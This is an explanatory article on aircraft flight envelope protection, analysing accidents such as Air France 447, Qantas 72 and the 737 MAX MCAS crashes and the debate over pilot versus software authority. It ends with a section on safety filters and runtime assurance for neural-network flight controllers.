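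BEA found that the crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, did not recognise the approaching stall and never diagnosed the stall itself. The pilots stalled the aircraft with stick movements that normal law would have made harmless, which supports the case for protection. But the ice that removed the protection also removed the autopilot and the speed readings. The crew therefore lost protection just when flying had become much harder, a risk that designers would miss if they considered each failure separately.

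### Does protection weaken pilots' skills?

One argument is that protection makes pilots dependent on it. Pilots gradually lose skills they rarely practice, and protection makes some skills, such as judging how close the wing is to a stall, less necessary in everyday flying. Because protection disappears only after failures, pilots then need those skills in difficult conditions and with little recent practice.

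BEA's records are consistent with this. In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. BEA traces his stall training to a simulator session in an A320 course completed in 2004. The only stall training listed for the other copilot was a single session in 1998. Both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, yet neither applied the procedure for it. FLYING's account of the BEA report links almost all the events that led to the crash to crew training and expectations.

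None of this shows that protection caused the lack of practice. Long flights on autopilot limit hand-flying on any airliner, and no airline crew practises stalls with passengers on board. Crews without fly-by-wire protection also mishandle stalls, as happened in the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 less than four months earlier.

Protection may also shape pilots' habits and expectations. After thousands of hours in normal law, where a full pull on the stick is safe, a pilot might pull back out of habit when it no longer is. This could explain the Air France copilot's actions, but there are other possible explanations. The Flight Safety Foundation describes his first pull as inadvertent, made while he was startled and trying to level the wings in turbulence.

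The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group concerned with private flying, believes overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). An autopilot replaces the pilot's flying for hours at a time, whereas envelope protection rarely intervenes, so evidence about autopilots applies only partly to envelope protection. A direct test of whether envelope protection erodes flying skills would give pilots of protected and unprotected airliners the same unexpected stall and compare their recoveries.

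The main reply is that protection prevents more accidents than it causes. By the end of 2025, generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights. At generation 3's recent rate, they would have had about 18 fatal loss-of-control accidents. Not all of the reduction is due to protection, but the generation 4 figures already include accidents caused by lost skills, if investigators classified them as loss of control. If protection had caused more of these accidents than it prevented, the other changes between the generations would have had to cut the rate by more than 91% alone. That is possible but hard to believe, because both generations flew under broadly similar rules and training standards in the past decade, when only generation 3 had any fatal loss-of-control accidents.

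Airlines can reduce the harm from pilots' dependence on envelope protection, even if the protection is clearly beneficial overall. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended changes to pilot training and flight simulators. Crews can use simulators to practise recovering from stalls in alternate law, while keeping normal law's protections on ordinary flights.

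## What happens when a protection acts on false data?

On Air France 447, the flight computers detected that their airspeed readings were unreliable and turned off the angle-of-attack protection. When wrong readings look valid, the protection stays active and may push the nose down in normal flight or do nothing while the wing stalls.

Tightening the limits to allow for sensor error, as a governor can, helps little here. On Qantas flight 72, one reading was wrong by 48°, several times the whole range of angles of attack an airliner uses. Engineers deal with errors of that size by fitting several sensors and writing rules for which readings to use.

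### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 carrying 315 people was cruising in smooth air at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose pitched down twice. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes this to the combination of a faulty data unit and a gap in the flight computers' rules.

The A330 has three data units that supply speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack to the flight computers. For most quantities the computers use the median, or middle, of the three values, so one wild reading has no effect. Angle of attack is harder because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. When air meets the aircraft from one side, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and the median may be wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and kept sensor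 3 as a check.

An average is vulnerable to a single bad value, so Airbus added three safeguards:

- If a reading differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- At other times, a rate limit stopped the average from changing abruptly.

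Airbus thought the aircraft could rely on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds in a sharp manoeuvre. After that, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without applying the rate limit or checking it against the median. A fault could corrupt that sample if it disappeared within a second and returned when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The step had seemed safe because a fault lasting more than a second would already have led to rejection.

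That is what happened on Qantas 72. Data unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation:

| Time from first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
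| Under 1 second, spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds, second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds, spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The rate limit now made things worse, because it slowed the return to the correct value.

At 26° the computers' angle-of-attack protection responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 4° nose-down. A second function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added another 6°. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and for about two seconds the captain's pull on the stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he returned it to its original altitude.

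Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of at least four spikes caused a second, milder pitch-down, to 3.5° below the horizon. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The load factor near the aircraft's centre of gravity reached −0.8 g, which is within the −1 g limit of normal law, so it did not trigger the load factor protection. The protection's limits are meant to protect the structure, not people without seat belts.

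According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the captain, Kevin Sullivan, first pulled the stick fully back, then released it and made small nose-up inputs until the aircraft responded. Sullivan credits his US Navy training for this response and doubts that most pilots would do it by instinct. If he had still been holding the stick fully back when control returned, the aircraft could have pulled up hard and injured more people.

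Spare computers did not prevent the second pitch-down. Each flight control computer has two channels, programmed by different teams, that check each other's results. Because the channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, their results differed, and other computers took over. But those computers ran the same algorithm on the same data. Using separate teams can catch coding mistakes, but here both teams had correctly programmed a flawed specification. The angle-of-attack protection stayed on until after the second pitch-down, when the computers had recorded enough faults to leave normal law.

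### Why testing missed the flaw

Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing a problem found in flight testing. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, originally used the A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second memory. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, and the new version passed its reviews, simulations and tests.

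Those tests included the situation that had led to the redesign and the kinds of fault engineers already knew about. The algorithm could handle a sudden jump, a steady drift, a single spike and most patterns of several spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The manufacturer's analysis of how the data unit might fail did not mention repeated spikes. Nobody had a reason to try two spikes exactly 1.2 seconds apart, and there were too many possible input patterns to test them all.

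The safety engineers had foreseen a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. They rated it "hazardous" and set a target of less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. They found only one way it could happen, which was for two data units to give wrong angles at the same time, and calculated from the manufacturers' failure rates that this was rare enough. Nobody had thought that a single faulty unit could also cause it, so the calculation left out that possibility.

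By 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only known case in which spikes from one unit had caused a pitch-down. That is a rate of about 3.6 events per 100 million hours, which was within the certification guidance for a hazardous event but about 36 times Airbus's own target. One event is weak evidence about a rate, but if the target had been met, the chance of seeing even one would have been less than 3%.

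Years of safe operation had not exposed the flaw either, evidently because the spikes had never occurred in the pattern that triggered it. In 2006, the same data unit on the same aircraft had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path.

ATSB concludes that a systematic study of every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially at the transitions between them, could probably have found the problem. Studying a whole flight control system this way would be impractical, but the 1991 redesign changed only a small part of one. The investigators could not establish how much of this analysis Airbus had done. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern could not cause another pitch-down.

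### Two sensors frozen together

On Qantas 72, two of the three data units were working correctly, so using the median would have prevented the accident. The median does not help when two sensors fail in the same way. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes what followed.

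The frozen sensors caused no trouble at first because their reading of 4.5° was below alpha-prot, the angle at which the protection takes over. But alpha-prot falls as the Mach number rises, and at Mach 0.675, close to 31,000 feet, it was 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection began to lower the nose.

Normally this reduces the measured angle, and the protection stops pushing when the angle reaches alpha-prot. Here the reading could not change however far the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose still fell to 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

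Pulling the stick far enough back worked because it commanded an angle above the frozen reading of 4.5°, so the computers raised the nose. But alpha-max, the largest angle the stick can command, also falls as Mach number increases. If it had dropped below the frozen reading, even full back stick would have commanded an angle smaller than that reading, and the nose would have kept going down. Airbus warned all A320-family operators about this possibility a month later.

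The crew held the stick more than halfway back for nearly an hour. They searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. An onboard maintenance message pointed to sensor 3, the one that was working, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, saw no change and switched it back on. The technicians then studied the three readings and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the aircraft entered alternate law, the protection stopped and they could release the stick.

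When the protection began to push the nose down, the computers were calculating the angle from the two frozen sensors, 1 and 2, and using the correct one, sensor 3, only as a check. They did not reject sensor 3 until 62 seconds later, so the vote against it did not start the descent.

If the check rejected any sensor, it would be the correct one. The A321's computers compared each reading with the mean of all three. Suppose the two frozen sensors read 4.5° and the correct one reads 1.5°. The mean is 3.5°, so the frozen readings are each 1° from it and the correct reading is 2° from it. Whenever two wrong readings match, the correct one is twice as far from the mean as they are.

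The same fault can make a protection miss a real stall. In November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a leased A320, was on a check flight from Perpignan before being returned to its owner. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier. The water froze soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and both sensors stopped moving.

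Air traffic controllers had refused the crew's request to perform manoeuvres, so the crew shortened the programme and improvised. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reports that they checked the angle-of-attack protection about an hour into the flight, while approaching the airport. In such a check, pilots slow the aircraft until the protection stops the angle from rising further. But two sensors were still showing the angle from the cruise, so the protection did not respond to the rise. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

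A frozen sensor can cause a false alarm or a missed limit, depending on what the aircraft does next. If the aircraft speeds up, alpha-prot may fall below the frozen value, as it did on the Lufthansa flight. If it slows down, the true angle of attack may rise past the limit while the reading stays the same. Making the protection harder to trigger reduces false alarms but makes missed limits more likely.

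European regulators had already dealt with a similar problem on the A320 family. An emergency procedure in EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) required crews to keep one data unit on and switch off the other two if the alpha-prot marking on the speed display jumped by more than 30 knots in a manoeuvre. After the Lufthansa incident, EASA ordered a new emergency procedure, and in 2015 it issued a directive on replacing the sensors. The emergency procedures removed the protection because crews had no reliable way to correct its data.

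### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much simpler system, and its failures were far more deadly. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that trimmed the tailplane nose-down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and at high angles of attack their housings produce extra lift that makes the nose too easy to raise. MCAS was meant to restore the heavier control feel that certification rules require.

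On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could move the tailplane by up to 2.5°. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the pilot undid only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement, each one would add a degree of nose-down trim. Eventually the pilot could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

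In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor had set off repeated nose-down trim.

People disagree about whether MCAS counts as envelope protection. Those who think it doesn't argue that it did not enforce a maximum angle of attack, so a determined pilot could still stall the aircraft. Its purpose was to make the controls feel right, and Boeing has said it was not an anti-stall system. On this view, the MAX crashes are evidence about badly designed trim software, but not much evidence about Airbus's protections or those on Boeing's 777.

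One argument for counting MCAS as a protection is that it made it harder for a pilot to raise the nose as the aircraft approached a stall, much as a soft protection does. In the Qantas accident, six of the ten degrees of elevator movement came from the function that counters pitch-up. Like MCAS, that function corrects a handling tendency and enforces no maximum angle. The ATSB still classes it as one of the A330's flight envelope mechanisms, so it is hard to see why MCAS should not count as well.

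The second view seems more useful for anyone designing a protection, because false data has the same effect whatever the software is called. The differences in design mattered more than the name. The A330's false command moved the elevators, which were free to return within a couple of seconds. MCAS moved the tailplane, which stayed in its new position, and MCAS could repeat the movement indefinitely. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also acts only once for each high-angle event and never moves the tailplane further than the pilot can counter with the column.

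JetBlue flight 1230 resembles Qantas 72, but nothing published so far shows that a protection acted on false data. On 30 October 2025, the A320 suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline traced the movement to a faulty computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. Airbus found that this type of computer, with one version of its software, was vulnerable to solar flares, and regulators ordered replacements or modifications before the next flight. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of US investigators' records, describes the software's design as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as ongoing.

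### When extra sensors help

With one sensor, a computer has no second reading to check the first against. With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is wrong, so the safe response is usually to switch off the function that uses them. With three, it can ignore one bad reading and continue, but only if the other two are right.

The benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor freezes on one flight in 10,000. If the freezes are independent, two of the three sensors will freeze together on about one flight in 33 million. But if one freeze in a hundred has a cause that also freezes a second sensor, two will freeze together on about one flight in 330,000. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. Sensors of the same type, on the same aircraft, flying through the same cold air after the same wash, can fail for many of the same reasons.

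Comparing sensors can reveal errors even when they share a common cause. The ATSB investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes let water disturb the airspeed readings of all three systems. The crew did not notice the errors, but the computers detected them and disconnected the autopilot. Voting is most dangerous when the wrong readings agree with each other, as they may if the sensors freeze at the same moment in steady flight.

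A different kind of measurement protects better than a fourth identical sensor. The ATSB mentions comparing angle of attack with pitch as one check that could have caught the Qantas spikes. In still air with the wings roughly level, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the flight path angle, and neither of those requires a vane in the airflow. When the Lufthansa captain took over, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. At its speed, the flight path was about 5° below the horizon, so the true angle of attack was roughly 2°, not 4.5°.

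This check is less reliable in vertical wind because, at that speed, a wind of about 800 feet per minute up or down changes the angle of attack by 1° without changing the pitch or the path over the ground. A computer that gives the calculation too much weight could reject good sensors in a violent downdraught, when the crew might need the protection most, while one that gives it too little would accept the frozen sensors. If the computer cannot determine which readings are right, it can still switch the protection off and warn the crew, but that leaves them with the problem the Air France pilots faced.

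## Should the pilot or the protection have the last word?

On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, the protection wrongly overrode pilots who were flying correctly. On Air France 447, the pilots made the mistake, and the protection that would have stopped them had already switched off. Pilots can override soft limits but not hard ones, so a hard limit does harm when the software is wrong, and a soft limit does harm when the pilot is wrong. Airbus and Boeing have disagreed for decades about which of these mistakes is worse.

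### What each side claims

The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot act at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes the A320's angle-of-attack protection as a way to let the pilot pull the stick fully back and get the aircraft's maximum performance with little risk of a stall or loss of control. Without such protection, a pilot in an emergency has to find the limit by feel and may stop well short of it or go past it.

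A pilot who hesitates to pull hard gains much less height. In the earlier example of an Airbus flying towards high ground at 250 knots, a full pull produces 2.5 g. One g supports the weight and the other 1.5 curve the path upwards, so the aircraft climbs about 66 metres in three seconds. If the pilot pulls only 1.5 g, for fear of stalling or damaging the aircraft, it climbs about 22 metres in the same time.

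The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Boeing's design philosophy gives the pilot final authority, so its protections resist the pilot's inputs but can be overridden when the pilot has a reason to continue. A pilot about to hit a mountain may reasonably choose to risk damaging the wing to avoid it. In its special conditions for a Bombardier business jet, the FAA acknowledges that some pilots are used to being able to exceed the normal limits in extreme emergencies. According to EASA's *Normal Load Factor limiting System* (2010), a conventional aircraft may be able to exceed its structural limits when it is fast, low and light, with its centre of gravity far back.

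Airbus has replied that pilots rarely, if ever, use the extra capacity to avoid a collision. It also argues that its other protections would have prevented most of the upsets in which pilots exceeded the structural limits while recovering.

The case for letting the pilot override the protection differs by limit. Exceeding the load factor limit can help, because the structure should hold up to 3.75 g and the wing in the example could produce 4.3 g at 250 knots. Below about 190 knots, though, the wing stalls before it reaches that limit, so being able to override it is no use. Exceeding the angle-of-attack limit gains almost nothing, because alpha-max is already just short of the stall. A pilot who could override the angle-of-attack protection would therefore benefit mainly when the protection had gone wrong.

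### A recovery beyond the structural limits

China Airlines flight 006 is the usual example of a crew that needed to exceed the load factor limit. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one engine lost power. The aircraft slowed while the crew dealt with the engine, then rolled over and dived through cloud. It fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes before the captain regained control below 10,000 feet. The load factor reached about 5 g, twice the limit and well above the usual ultimate load factor of 3.75 g. The dive tore pieces off the tail and permanently bent the wings, but the aircraft landed at San Francisco and all 274 people on board survived.

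It is less clear that the crew needed 5 g. If the speed stays constant, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of

(V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where γ is the angle of the dive and n the load factor. Suppose the dive was at 45° and 250 metres per second. A 5 g pull then uses about 1,500 feet and a 2.5 g pull about 3,700 feet. The difference of some 2,200 feet would not have mattered to an aircraft that levelled off more than 9,000 feet above the sea. Over high ground it could have decided the outcome.

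A protected aircraft might also never have entered the dive, because a hard bank limit would have resisted the roll that started it. That supports Airbus's reply, if the protections keep working through whatever starts the upset. But the accident shows that a structure can have a large reserve of strength that a hard limit prevents the pilot from using. It is hard to know how large that reserve is on a given day. The 747, for example, had burned most of its fuel, so its wings were carrying less weight than the designers had to allow for.

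### Habsheim

The first fatal A320 accident started the public argument about hard limits. On 26 June 1988, Air France flight 296 made a low pass at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France with 136 people on board. It hit the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

The official inquiry blamed the way the crew flew the pass. They flew at about 30 feet, lower than the trees ahead, with the engines at idle, and let the speed fall until the aircraft was close to its maximum angle of attack. They applied full power too late. The captain, Michel Asseline, disputed this. He claimed that the engines had responded too slowly and that the computers had kept him from raising the nose, and he questioned whether the flight recorder data were genuine.

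Part of Asseline's claim is consistent with the design, since the protection is meant to prevent a higher angle of attack. But a higher angle probably would not have lifted the aircraft over the trees. With its engines at idle, an aircraft can climb only by giving up speed, and this one had very little left. It needed thrust, and a jet engine takes several seconds to accelerate from idle. If the pilot had been able to pull past alpha-max, the aircraft might well have stalled into the trees instead of entering them under control.

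A better complaint would be that a protection had kept an aircraft from reaching its own limit. Investigators documented such a case two decades later.

### The unused 3.5 degrees

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The aircraft still had enough electrical power to stay in normal law, so its envelope protections remained active until it hit the water.

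Sullenberger flew most of the descent at or slightly below the lowest speed that the A320 displays as leaving a proper margin above the stall. In the last 200 feet, he was 15 to 19 knots below it. An Airbus simulation indicated that the angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down. He began to pull back on the stick at about 100 feet and held it against its rear stop for the last two seconds.

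The NTSB gives these figures for the touchdown:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Airspeed | 125 knots |
| Pitch angle | 9.5° nose-up |
| Flight path | 3.4° downwards |
| Angle of attack | 13° to 14° |
| Alpha-max in this configuration | 17.5° |
| Remaining margin | About 3.5° |

Full back stick normally commands alpha-max. But the protection mode includes damping that can weaken the response to the stick, and in the last 50 feet this damping limited how far the nose came up.

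The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, compares this with the 3.5 feet per second assumed in certification and reports that the pressure on the fuselage was more than twice the certified value. The unused margin could have softened the impact but would probably not have brought it within the design assumptions. If the extra 3.5° had added 15% to the lift for one second, the descent rate would have fallen by about 5 feet per second to about 7.5, which is still more than twice the assumed rate.

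The NTSB puts more weight on the low airspeed, which left little energy for the flare, the final nose-up movement that slows the descent. Pilots later attempted the ditching in a simulator, aiming for a flight path 0.5° below horizontal. In 11 of the 12 valid attempts, the path at touchdown was between 1.5° and 3.6° below horizontal. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed fall until the aircraft settled. At a high enough speed, the angle of attack stays below the point where the protection acts.

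Sullenberger had believed he was flying fast enough. The A320 has a voice warning for low speed, but ground proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of them sounded during the final descent. The investigators concluded that these alerts had probably suppressed the speed warning. That warning might have prompted the crew to fly fast enough to avoid triggering the envelope protection.

The main reply to critics is that the protection also kept the aircraft from stalling. Sullenberger could hold full back stick just above the river, at 125 knots and with almost no thrust, without having to judge how close the wing was to stalling. A stall at that height could have been much worse than a hard touchdown. The NTSB adds that the aircraft gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.5° of angle of attack left unused,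 unless "available" means what the control law allowed.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* asked the FAA for better training rather than an override or a new control law. Recommendation A-10-74 would require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach pilots about the features of the protection that can affect the pitch response in normal law, which Airbus's training had not covered. Knowing about the damping gives a pilot one more reason to keep the speed up, but it would not have given Sullenberger the missing degrees once he was slow.

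This accident is evidence against heavy damping near a limit. It is only weak evidence against alpha-max itself, because the aircraft never reached that angle. A soft limit at the same angle, with the same damping below it, would have been no better.

### A limiter that predicted a stall

Gulfstream's GVII business jets, the G500 and G600, had a more serious version of this problem. In February 2020 and again in April 2022, their angle-of-attack limiter, a hard protection, engaged during the flare in gusty air, and the aircraft landed hard enough to be damaged. Both pilots were holding full back stick at touchdown. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation Airplanes* (2022), the limiter had overridden them because the control law "erroneously predicted" that their inputs would take the wing past its stall angle.

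The computers made this prediction from the angle of attack, its rate of change and the pilot's stick movements. A limiter, like a reference governor, has to look ahead, which can cause false alarms. Suppose an aircraft's angle of attack is 8°, its limit is 12°, and its controls can slow a rise in the angle by 3° per second each second. If a gust and a sharp pull on the stick together raise the angle by 6° per second, it will rise another 6²/(2 × 3) = 6°, to 14°, before it stops, so the limiter has to act immediately. But if the gust dies away a moment later, or the pilot was about to push forward anyway, the limiter has commanded the nose down just above the runway when there was no stall to prevent.

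The FAA attributes the unintended engagements mainly to the pilots' rapid, large, alternating stick movements in response to the gusts. Albright (2022), who flies the type, blames the pilots. The pilot in 2020 was landing at night in gusts of 27 knots and flying about 15 knots slower than the manual recommended. The pilot also approached with one wing low and about 7° of sideslip, so the air met the aircraft partly from the side. The limiter acts earlier when sideslip exceeds 4°.

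Albright also notes that the small fleet of business jets had made over 37,000 landings with only two such events, or about one in 18,500. At that rate, the fly-by-wire airliners of generation 4, which made about 21 million flights in 2025, would have had more than 1,100 hard landings that year. Two events give only a rough estimate, but the comparison shows why a regulator might not accept the rate. Designers should also expect pilots to move the stick quickly, especially in gusty air, even if doing so goes against the manual.

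The FAA first required higher approach speeds and reduced the crosswind limit. After the second landing, it banned landings in winds above 15 knots or with gusts of more than 5 knots. When Albright checked one day that May, winds at more than half of the suitable airports in the mainland United States exceeded those limits. Flying quotes Gulfstream acknowledging that the limiter had contributed to the first hard landing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation Airplanes* (2023) then required new flight control software, and installing it ended the restrictions. The agency had treated the limiter's behaviour as an unsafe condition, not only a gap in training, but did not ask Gulfstream to let pilots override the limiter.

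### What certification requires

US certification does not require that pilots be able to override a protection. The ordinary rules were written for older devices such as stick shakers, which warn of a stall, and stick pushers, which lower the nose. For an aircraft with hard angle-of-attack protection, the FAA therefore writes special conditions that aim for an equal level of safety. In its 2018 conditions for the GVII-G500, the FAA stated that the crew cannot override the limiter, and it allowed this.

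In return, the same conditions require the manufacturer to show that pilots cannot stall the aircraft in the required manoeuvres, as on the A321XLR, and that gusts and wind shear at low speed cannot stall it either. The protection must allow for ice and remain available if the flaps or slats stick in an abnormal position that is likely after a failure. The aircraft also needs a conventional stall warning as a backup, unless the manufacturer can show that failure of the protection is extremely improbable.

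Some details are negotiable. In icing conditions, for example, the GVII rules require abrupt approaches to the limit only at decelerations of up to 3 knots per second. The FAA set the figure for the A321XLR at 2 knots per second, and Boeing asked for 3, the figure that applied to Airbus's A350. The FAA refused because the A321XLR's control system is based on that of an earlier A321 that the agency had certified at 2.

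Two of the GVII conditions deal directly with the pilot's authority. The crew must always be able to *reduce* the angle of attack with the normal controls, and the aircraft's response must not be "unduly damped" or much slower than a conventional airliner's when the pilot manoeuvres from normal operating speeds towards the limit.

The first condition guarantees only that the pilot can always lower the nose, which makes sense if the danger is a stall. But the crews of Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and the two Gulfstreams needed to raise the nose, or stop it from falling. A hard limit cannot always allow that, so their safety depended on the protection being right.

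The second condition describes the fault on the Hudson almost exactly, but it might not have applied there, because it covers manoeuvres that start from scheduled speeds and Sullenberger was flying well below those. The GVII had to meet it too, but its limiter still took nose-up control away from two pilots in the flare. The problem, caused by a combination of gusts and stick movements, had reached service despite certification tests.

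### Ways to hand over control

Designers can let pilots overrule a protection in several ways, each of which requires something different from a pilot who may have been startled a few seconds earlier.

| Method | Example | What the pilot has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra force | Boeing 777 | Keep pulling or turning against resistance | Works equally well for a pilot who is wrong |
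| Override switch | F-16 | Recognise the problem, then hold a switch while moving the stick | Takes time and training |
| Switching off data units | A320 family | Work out which data are false and turn off the right units | Slow, and removes the protection |
| Automatic reversion | Airbus, after detected failures | Notice that the control law has changed and fly accordingly | Can remove the protection when the crew most needs it |

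The F-16 shows why even a fighter with a strong limiter may need an override switch. If the pilot runs out of speed with the nose high, the aircraft can pass its angle-of-attack limit and settle into a deep stall, a stable condition in which it falls with its nose far above its direction of travel. The computers then hold the tail surfaces at full nose-down, which is not enough to break the stall. To recover, the pilot has to hold the manual pitch override switch, which restores the stick's control of the tail, and rock the nose up and down in time with the aircraft's own motion until it swings low enough. A limiter that blocked every nose-up command at a high angle of attack would prevent this recovery.

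The switch suits a deep stall because pilots can recognise the stall, can learn the procedure in advance, and have time to use it at high altitude. The switch would have been useless on the Hudson, where Sullenberger held full back stick for two seconds, or during a Gulfstream's landing flare. Switching off data units is slower still, as the Lufthansa crew found.

Automatic reversion requires no prior action from the pilot, but it depends on the computers detecting their own problem. It came too late to help on Qantas 72, and on Air France 447 it left a startled crew without stall protection.

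Extra force is the only one of the four that a pilot can use within a second or two, without first diagnosing the problem. But the computer can't distinguish an instinctive pull from a considered one. The Air France copilot kept pulling back while a stall warning sounded, so a heavy control column might not have stopped him either. It might have helped the other pilot notice the long pull, because the two columns on a Boeing move together, while Airbus sidesticks move independently.

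For problems in the last seconds before landing, changing the protection looks more promising than adding an override. Gulfstream changed the protection in its new software. Albright was told that Dassault's Falcon 8X has a separate landing mode that keeps the pilot from running out of pitch control in the flare. Such a mode slightly raises the risk of stalling a few feet above the runway, but it leaves the pilot able to stop the descent.

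## How can a learned controller be kept inside a safe region?

Pilots are given final authority because of their training and judgement. The case for giving a neural network the same authority is weaker, because its designers often cannot predict what it will command in situations they did not test. Engineers therefore pair the network with a simpler component that they can analyse, which can change the network's target, change its action, or take control away from it.

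### Switching, filtering and governing

The sliding object from the governor example shows how these differ. Its position must not exceed 1, and its actuator can change its speed by at most 0.1 per second. Suppose a neural network chooses the acceleration every tenth of a second. The object is at 0.945, moving towards 1 at a speed of 0.1, and the network's proposed acceleration is zero. Full braking now would stop the object at 0.995. If it coasts for one step, it will be at 0.955, and full braking will stop it only at 1.005.

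In runtime assurance, a monitor allows an untrusted controller's proposed action only if a trusted backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup, which here applies full braking. Coasting fails this test, so the backup takes over and the object stops at 0.995.

A safety filter can apply the same test, but it replaces a failing action with the nearest one that passes. If the object brakes at a rate b for one step and then brakes fully, it stops exactly at 1 when

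0.955 − 0.005b + (0.1 − 0.1b)²/0.2 = 1

This gives b ≈ 0.049, or about half of full braking. The network stays in control, and if it outputs full braking at the next step, the filter passes that on unchanged.

A reference governor changes the target that a controller tracks, so it has to predict how that controller will respond. If the controller is a neural network, the closed loop is no longer linear and the governor's short list of inequalities does not apply. It is simpler to put the governor below the network. The network sets a target position, the governor adjusts it, and the original controller moves the object towards the adjusted target. The standard proof then applies, because the loop it covers has no learned parts. This arrangement is more conservative than the filter. The governor stops raising the target when the object reaches about 0.81, so the object starts slowing down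 well before 0.945.

On an aircraft, one command can be both an action and a target. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flies a simulated X-62A, a modified F-16, by commanding engine power, roll rate and load factor, which the flight controls below it treat as targets. A component that limits these commands therefore filters the network's actions and also does much the same job as a reference governor.

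### Where the safe set comes from

Each arrangement needs a set of states from which the system can stay safe. Reachability analysis finds the largest such set. It marks every state that breaks a limit, then every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the largest safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) puts the practical limit for the exact calculation at six continuous variables, which is too few for most aircraft models.

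Engineers can instead derive a smaller invariant set from the equations of motion, as they do for a governor or a control barrier function. Or they can predict what the backup would do from the current state. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use prediction on the real X-62A. Their software simulates a backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds and calculates

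h_I = min(smallest value of h during the manoeuvre, h_b at the end)

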